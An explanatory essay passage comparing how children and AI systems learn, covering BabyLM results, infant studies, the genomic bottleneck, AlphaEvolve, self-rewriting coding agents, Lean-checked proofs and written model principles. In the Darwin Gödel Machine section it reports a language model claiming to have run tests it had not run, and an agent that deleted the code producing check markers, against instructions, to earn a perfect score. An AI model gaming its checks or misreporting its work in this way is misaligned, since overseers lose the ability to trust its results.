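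Turing's notebook with blank pages is, however, a fair description of how GPT-2 starts out. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, who had rebuilt LeCun's postcode network, wrote a program of about 1,000 lines that trains GPT-2 without the usual software libraries. At 40 characters a line and 8 binary digits a character, the program takes up about 320,000 binary digits, roughly twice the capacity of Turing's computer at Manchester. The initial parameters are random numbers, which the program then adjusts by training on text.

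### What a word count leaves out

A child also sees, touches, acts and talks to people. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10^15 bytes (16,000 waking hours at 20 megabytes a second), some 50 times as much data as the text that the largest models of the time were trained on. Most of those bytes repeat what the eyes sent a moment earlier, so they aren't comparable with bytes of text. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's work with several blind children in the 1980s is better evidence about the role of sight. The children learned language with only modest delays, so sight can't be the main reason why children need so few words.

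Conversation may help explain why children can learn language from far less data than language models need. Adults simplify what they say to small children and talk about things that are present, and the child can answer or ask questions. Frank lists this social input as one possible explanation for the gap, along with the senses and whatever evolution has built in. He adds that part of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

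### A hundred million words

Entrants in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller class. They may choose their own text or use the organisers' corpus, which mixes transcripts of conversations with children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's books and an encyclopedia in simple English.

The main test of grammar has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The review *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per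 cent.

Small models do much worse than their average on some points of grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling can run" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. A learner who had learned the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can run?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, although they hear few sentences that would correct it. The linguist Noam Chomsky took such cases as evidence that children are born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Small models barely beat guessing on tests of this rule, and Bazin and colleagues found no improvement when the training text grew from 10 million words to 50 million.

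Wilcox (2025) concludes more hopefully from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms a child might plausibly use. The two judgments are compatible. Models can learn most of the grammar in the 67,000 pairs from 100 million words without any built-in grammar, but they haven't learned the cases that Chomsky's argument rests on. That doesn't prove him right, because a better general learner might still learn them.

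Making the training text more childlike hasn't helped much. Models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children scored the same on the grammar test as models trained on Wikipedia. Sorting the text from easy to hard, as a parent or school might, brought no consistent gain either. If these models learned as children do, the choice of text should matter more. They also train on the same text several times, up to ten under the 2025 rules, while a child hears a sentence once and can return to it only from memory.

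The contest also had classes for pictures and conversation. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that the organisers closed both because few people entered, no model with pictures beat the organisers' own, and no model that learned from a teacher's feedback beat the best text-only entries. The feedback result is weak evidence about real conversation, because in the organisers' own version of that class a larger language model rewrote the learning model's sentences, with no pointing at objects.

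Progress has been slow. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 100-million-word class beat the organisers' baseline, a version of the 2024 winner. They also gave small models a new task through examples in the prompt, as GPT-3's users do, and found that the ability to learn this way does not reliably emerge from so little text. It depends on parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Earlier research found that these parts develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, whereas a child can learn the rules of a new board game after a small fraction of that much language.

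In the 2026 round, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word class on 8 September. An AI system that conducts research on its own designed the model. Its overall score of 42.25, an average of nine very different measures, was 0.45 points ahead of the best rival team. In the larger class, a model from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) ranked sixth of 55. It got 79 per cent of the grammar pairs right, but on a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes it scored only 21 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five answers.

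Some recent successes also stretch the idea of limiting a model to about as many words as a child encounters. Edman and Fraser's model (*Qwenfant*, 2026) led a new category for English, Dutch and Chinese after training on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Their model stayed within the word limit, but the large language model had itself been trained on more words than the limit allows.

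### Sixty-one hours of one childhood

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, gave a network both words and pictures from 61 hours of video. The video came from a camera that a boy called Sam wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and it covers about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period.

One half of the network turned a frame of video into a list of numbers, and the other half did the same with a piece of transcribed speech. Training moved the two lists closer together if the words and the frame came from the same moment, and further apart if they didn't. If people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view than when it isn't, the list for that word gradually moves closer to the lists for frames showing balls.

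To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from Sam's own videos, only one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly about 62 per cent of the time on 22 words, against 25 per cent for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored 67 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that words no longer matched their frames, the score fell almost to chance, so the network had learned from the pairing.

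The experiment shows that a fairly general learner can connect some nouns with objects using a small part of one child's experience. Scientific American quotes Brenden Lake, the senior author, as saying that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. The result supports him for everyday nouns. But accuracy fell to about 35 per cent on clean pictures of objects that Sam had never seen, and Mao also notes the trouble with unfamiliar scenes. The network's job was easier than Sam's in that people had already transcribed the speech, but harder in that it saw still frames and could not reach for anything. A typical child of 25 months says several hundred words and has begun to combine them.

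### What infants seem to expect

Lake had earlier argued for giving machines more to start with. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed that people learn quickly because from early in life they have an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, which they call "start-up software". They take no position on how much of this is inborn. In the video game *Frostbite*, one of their examples, DeepMind's DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player, despite having played for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long.

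The evidence on infants comes mostly from how long they look at things. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Then the researchers put a box in its way. The infants saw the screen either stop at the hidden box or, through a trick, swing through the space where the box should have been. They looked longer at the impossible swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. Critics replied that infants who aren't yet bored prefer familiar sights and that the full swing contains more movement.

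In Amanda Woodward's 1998 study, infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys, and then the toys changed places. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached along its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy. They did not react this way when a rod replaced the hand, so they apparently connected the hand, but not the rod, with a goal. Infants also generalise patterns of sound. Brasoveanu and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which seven-month-olds heard a few minutes of syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and could then tell that pattern from another, such as "ga ti ti", in syllables they had never heard.

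An infant of five months has already had hundreds of hours to watch objects, so its knowledge of them need not be inborn. In a cleaner test with animals, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks from hatching with a single object as their companion. When the object disappeared behind one of two screens, the chicks searched behind the screen that was large enough to hide it, although they had never seen one thing hide another. So at least one species hatches with some knowledge of how solid objects behave.

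Two later results weaken the argument that machines need such knowledge written in. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built a system that starts with random parameters and learns to predict the consequences of its moves. After two hours of play, it did better than human testers on the median of 26 Atari games. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, then showed it possible and impossible events like those in the infant studies. Its prediction error, a measure of surprise, was larger for the impossible events. Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance at telling the two apart. Machines seem able to learn about objects, at least, by watching. There is less evidence that they can learn about goals this way. In a 2023 comparison, networks did not reproduce what 11-month-olds expect of agents.

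Building in structure has so far helped only a little with language. Brasoveanu and colleagues added units to a transformer that represent relations between words separately from the words themselves, the distinction the seven-month-olds seem to make. After training on 10 million words, their best version scored 70.7 per cent on the grammar pairs, compared with 68.2 per cent for the best ordinary transformer. That 2.5-point gain closes only a small part of the gap with people.

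### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a broader case for innate structure in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). He argues that most animal behavior comes from wiring that the genome specifies. He points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning.

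The genome cannot contain that wiring as a list. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 binary digits:

10^11 × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 binary digits

The human genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 binary digits, about 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. The nematode's genome holds 200 million, far more than the 60,000 or so needed to specify the roughly 7,000 connections of its 302 neurons. A worm could therefore inherit its wiring connection by connection, and the wiring is much the same in every individual.

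Webster used the same shortage of space in the genome to support Turing's picture of a largely random infant brain. Zador draws the opposite conclusion. Animals behave competently soon after birth, and a list of connections wouldn't fit in the genome, so he argues that it must hold compact rules that generate the wiring when applied repeatedly, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours of this type". He calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and thinks it has a benefit. Rules short enough to fit can't be tailored to one situation, so selection favours circuits that work in many situations and that learning can adjust quickly.

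In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a small network to generate the parameters of a much larger one. This compressed the large network by several orders of magnitude, yet the large network still performed its task well before any training of its own. For harder tasks, the compressed version also gave the large network a head start on new tasks.

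The capacity argument is sound, but it doesn't settle what the compact rules are about. Six billion binary digits are enough for rules about objects, faces and grammar, or for the one good general learning rule that Turing hoped for. Foals and spiders show that inborn skill is possible, but the evidence for it is weakest in humans, whose newborns can't even hold up their heads.

### Evolution, school or neither?

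If children inherit a good starting point and a language model begins with random numbers, pretraining may have to provide what children get from both evolution and childhood. Karpathy discussed this idea in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. According to *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he posted it on 1 October 2025 in reply to the interview in which Sutton criticised language models.

Karpathy's example is a newborn zebra, which runs within minutes. A network with random parameters that had to learn running from rewards would only twitch. Evolution solved this "cold start" for the zebra. Nobody is going to run evolution again, but the internet has a huge amount of text to train on. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", he writes in the text that MarketNews reposted, because it sets billions of parameters to sensible values from which learning from rewards can start. He concedes that animals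 hardly ever learn this way, and says that the result is a kind of ghost of the people who wrote the training text, not an animal.

Comparing pretraining to evolution fits its role better than its content. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 500 times the capacity of a human genome, and they include the dates of battles and the plots of novels. Animals are born with no such knowledge. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope makes a related objection to comparing AI training with evolution. The animals of one generation take billions of learning steps, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die because their genes don't record it. Training a network keeps the results of every step in the parameters, as learning within a single life does. On this view, pretraining is more like a long schooling that passes on what earlier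 people found out.

Sutton rejects both comparisons. In the interview, he said that an animal tries something, sees what happens and adjusts, while a model that imitates text learns only what a person would say, has no goal in the world and gets no feedback on whether its words were true. He also said that squirrels don't go to school, and he regards what people share with squirrels as most of intelligence. He is right about the difference, though it is odd to say that a network that improves with every prediction isn't learning. Children also take a great deal on trust, such as the names of capital cities, which nobody discovers by trial and error. Sutton can answer that a child who asks for the name already knows how to act, so the dispute is partly about which kind of learning has to come first.

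Experiments could distinguish between these views. If pretraining plays the role of evolution, its benefit should not depend on the facts in the text, and it should help with subjects the text never mentions. Some evidence supports this. In 2021 Kevin Lu and colleagues reported that a transformer trained on text needed little adjustment to classify images and protein structures. Danielle Rothermel and colleagues then found that the original comparison used badly chosen step sizes. After they corrected these, training on text still helped, or at least did no harm, as long as all the parameters could keep learning.

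A more direct test would give a model a starting point that contains no facts. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this on a small scale by training a network on many tiny artificial languages, after which it could learn a new one from a handful of examples. But when they trained it on several million words of talk with children, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network. If a much richer start of this kind brought BabyLM models up to a child's level, that would strongly support Karpathy. If only real text has that effect, and only for subjects the text covers, schooling is the better description.

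Sutton predicts that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. Testing this requires comparing such systems with ones that start by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, overtook an earlier version that began by imitating human players, but only in Go. Nobody has yet made the same comparison in the real world, where children learn.

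## How do present systems combine the three routes?

A language model's network starts out as random numbers, but the finished product of 2026 contains work from all three routes:

| Part | Where it comes from | Nearest route |
|---|---|---|
| Network layout and training code | engineers write it | hand-programming |
| Parameters | training on text, then on tasks | learning |
| Rewards | people write tests or rate answers, and other networks learn to predict the ratings | hand-programming and learning |
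| Instructions and principles | people write them in ordinary language | hand-programming, though they work only through what the model has learned |
| Choice of design | developers train many trial models and keep what scores best | evolutionary search |

Developers usually have a reason for each design they try, so their trials resemble evolution only loosely. But they can't always explain the results. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google trained a transformer with each of several formulas for one kind of layer and compared the scores. He had no explanation for the winners and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Meta used one of the winning formulas in its Llama models.

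David So and colleagues at Google automated such trials in 2021. Their evolutionary search changed a transformer's code at random, trained each variant briefly and kept the better ones. The resulting design made two main changes to the usual one, both small. With about 500 million parameters, it matched an older Google design using a quarter of the computing.

### A language model that proposes the mutations

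Random changes break most programs, but a language model can propose better changes. Google DeepMind showed this in 2023 with FunSearch. A language model wrote new versions of one short function, and a program scored them. FunSearch found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described its successor. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. A user supplies a starting program, marks the sections that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. One cycle then has five steps, which the paper illustrates with a program that trains a network to recognise pictures:

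1. **Program store.** A database holds earlier programs and their scores. It supplies one program to improve, which gets 86.2 per cent of pictures right, and another for inspiration, which gets 79.6 per cent.
2. **Prompt.** Ordinary code combines both programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
3. **Edited code.** One of Google's Gemini language models replies that the network is too small. It lists the exact lines to replace and their replacements, which double the number of blocks in the network from three to six and add a penalty for large weights.
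4. **Automatic score.** AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program. Quick tests eliminate the worst candidates before the expensive tests begin.
5. **Selection.** Promising programs go into the database, which favours good ones as future parents but also keeps different kinds of program.

Turing expected that an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could think of a mutation to fix it. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes based on the code and its test results. The model can misdiagnose a weakness without doing much harm, because the score determines which changes are kept.

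AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method needs 8 multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Like Strassen's, it can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which is 4^6, the number of multiplications falls by about 12 per cent:

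(48 ÷ 49)^6 ≈ 0.88

The new method used complex numbers, which take longer to multiply than ordinary numbers, so at first it saved no time on calculations with ordinary numbers. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues published a version without complex numbers.

To find the multiplication method, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and evolved that program through 15 mutations. Evolution thus improved a learner, as in Chalmers's experiment, rather than the method itself. A hand-written test rounded the learner's numbers and checked that the method was exact. The improved programs beat the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix.

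The data-centre result is easier to follow. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, and a machine that has run out of one can't use what it has left of the other. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of both on machine A, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take half the free processor capacity but a tenth of the free memory on machine B, the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The job goes to machine A, so machine B isn't left with memory it can't use.

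AlphaEvolve used a learned model and evolutionary search to produce a short, explicit scheduling rule of the kind people write by hand. It tested candidate rules in a simulator, using records of past jobs. Google adopted the best one, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google chose this rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

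Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems with parts of the system removed. Results were clearly worse when the language model received the same starting program every time instead of the best earlier programs, so the evolutionary part matters. On matrix multiplication, using only a small language model also made results worse. They did not test random edits in place of the language model. The best evidence on how well random edits would work is the record of genetic programming, which hardly ever produced programs of this size.

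Designing the scoring function can take a lot of human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search is easier to reproduce. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

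A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. Since the agent is code, it can edit itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proofs with tests.

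Their system began with a single simple agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second language model read a record of one of the parent's failures and suggested an improvement, and the parent made that change to a copy of its own code. If the new agent could still edit code, the system added it to the archive. The language models' parameters never changed.

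The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few offspring:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves 40 per cent and has no working offspring gets 0.27. The system is therefore almost three times as likely to choose the weaker agent.

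Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
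| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping an archive made the largest difference. When the system can build only on the latest agent, one bad change holds back everything that follows. Letting improved agents make the changes added about 10 points. These comparisons are not quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the last two versions in the table cost about $10,000 each. The score of 38 per cent is also too high, because the system chose the winner using those same 50 tasks. On all 225 Polyglot tasks, the winner scored 30.7 per cent, still more than twice the starting agent's 14.2.

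Eighty variants is a tiny number for an evolutionary search. NEAT tested thousands of networks just to solve "exclusive or". But testing each agent here on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About half the new agents could still edit code and went on to these tests, which therefore accounted for at least $14,000 of the total cost.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it hadn't. The agent's code recorded markers whenever the model used a tool. A hidden checking program looked for those markers in the model's text, where their presence would mean the model was imitating a tool's output. One agent got a perfect score after two changes because it had deleted the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67 out of 2. As with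 Ofria's self-copying programs, selection kept a variant that had got around the test, although here a model that can read instructions proposed the changes.

Later systems are designed to get more information from each test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well all its descendants perform. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several failures before changing anything. Suppose a task needs five parts of an agent to work and one is broken. After a single failure, the editor has a one-in-five chance of picking the broken part. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to one in two. The system also compares agents from different lines on the same task. These comparisons address the credit-assignment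 problem that Friedberg's Learner could not overcome, although the system relies on a language model to interpret the evidence.

The method raised the Polyglot score of an agent using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by changing only the agent's code. This gain isn't directly comparable with that of the 2025 system, which used a different model. But it shows how much changes to an agent's code can improve its performance while the model's learned parameters stay fixed.

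The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the hand-written procedure that turned failures into suggestions. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Improvements in how the system modifies itself, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, carried over from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading mathematics. The language models and tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

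### Proofs from a model, rules from people

An agent can fool a test it can change. In mathematics, people have written checkers that are much harder to fool. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. If a proof has established that all multiples of 4 are even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, the kernel accepts the conclusion that 12 is even. It would reject the conclusion that 15 is even, however convincing the explanation beside it.

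On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to check by reading. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library certified it the next day on four grounds:

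- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

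Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checks used an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with them, whereas the agent that deleted its markers faced no such barrier.

This division of labour avoids the problem that stalled Cyc. The rules of logic are few and people agree on them, so writing them by hand is practical. The proof is enormous, but a learned model produced most of it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intend, because a proof checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Two of the four grounds deal with that risk.

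A checker also doesn't explain a proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft of a readable account (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright, so mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could fully explain why.

Lean played a major role in the Navier–Stokes results of September 2026 as well, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Checkers such as Lean can also provide rewards during training. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from proofs that Lean accepted.

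### Teaching in writing

Turing expected a teacher to need fewer rewards once the machine understood orders. Companies now write long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". The spec sets out a chain of command that puts the company's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a 2025 version that also covers how to balance users' autonomy against possible harm and gives default guidance on tone and formatting.

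Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mainly on the model's judgment. It explains the reasons for its principles and adds a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. It applies to Anthropic's main public models but not to every model the company trains.

A developer can put such a document in the prompt, where it acts as an instruction, or use it to make training data. In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a model wrote an answer, criticised it in light of a written principle, and revised it. The researchers trained the model on the revised answers. Then a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, another network learned to predict such choices, and its predictions served as rewards. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company now uses the constitution at several stages of training.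 Claude writes conversations in which the document is relevant, writes answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers. All of this material can help train later models.

Turing's limit on rewards shows the advantage of teaching with a written document. The constitution has about 23,000 words. A common rough estimate for English is five letters a word and one binary digit of information a letter, which gives about 115,000 binary digits. A person who only picks the better of two answers supplies at most one digit each time, so they would need at least that many choices to convey as much. The document saves this work only because pretraining has already taught the model English.

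The effects of written principles are harder to predict than those of an expert system's rules. Changing a sentence in a constitution affects a trained model only through new training or a new prompt, and nobody can calculate the effect in advance. A model that misunderstands a principle may also write misleading examples and then rank them highly.

Older experiments give only a partial idea of how much the wording matters. In Anthropic's 2022 work, using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the revised answers were. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic found that a single general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, could produce much of the desired behaviour, while detailed principles gave finer control. Both experiments used much weaker models and shorter lists of principles than those used in 2026. To measure what a current document contributes,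 a company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

### Exchanging one part at a time

Experiments on other parts of these systems give clearer answers. Zhang and colleagues put different language models into the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent and its best one, which separates the effect of the code from the effect of the learned parameters:

| Test and language model | First agent's code | Evolved code |
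|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, switching to a newer Claude model did not help with the original code, but the evolved code tripled that model's score. On Polyglot, the evolved code raised each Claude model's score by just over one point, and both did better with the original code than o3-mini did with the evolved code. Zhang and colleagues take the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but such small gains are weak support. How much the code contributes evidently depends on the task and on what the model can already do.

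Researchers have also separated the effects of rewards from those of pretraining. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it further using only rewards, with no worked examples. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues compared several pretrained models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved as many or more when given hundreds of attempts. In those experiments, rewards mostly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. This may not apply to the much larger reinforcement learning runs of 2026, which produced models that have solved problems still open when their training text was written.

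A language model trained only with rewards, without pretraining, would face the cold start that Karpathy described, because it would almost never write a correct proof by chance. Nobody has completely removed the hand-written part, because every learner and evolutionary search needs one.
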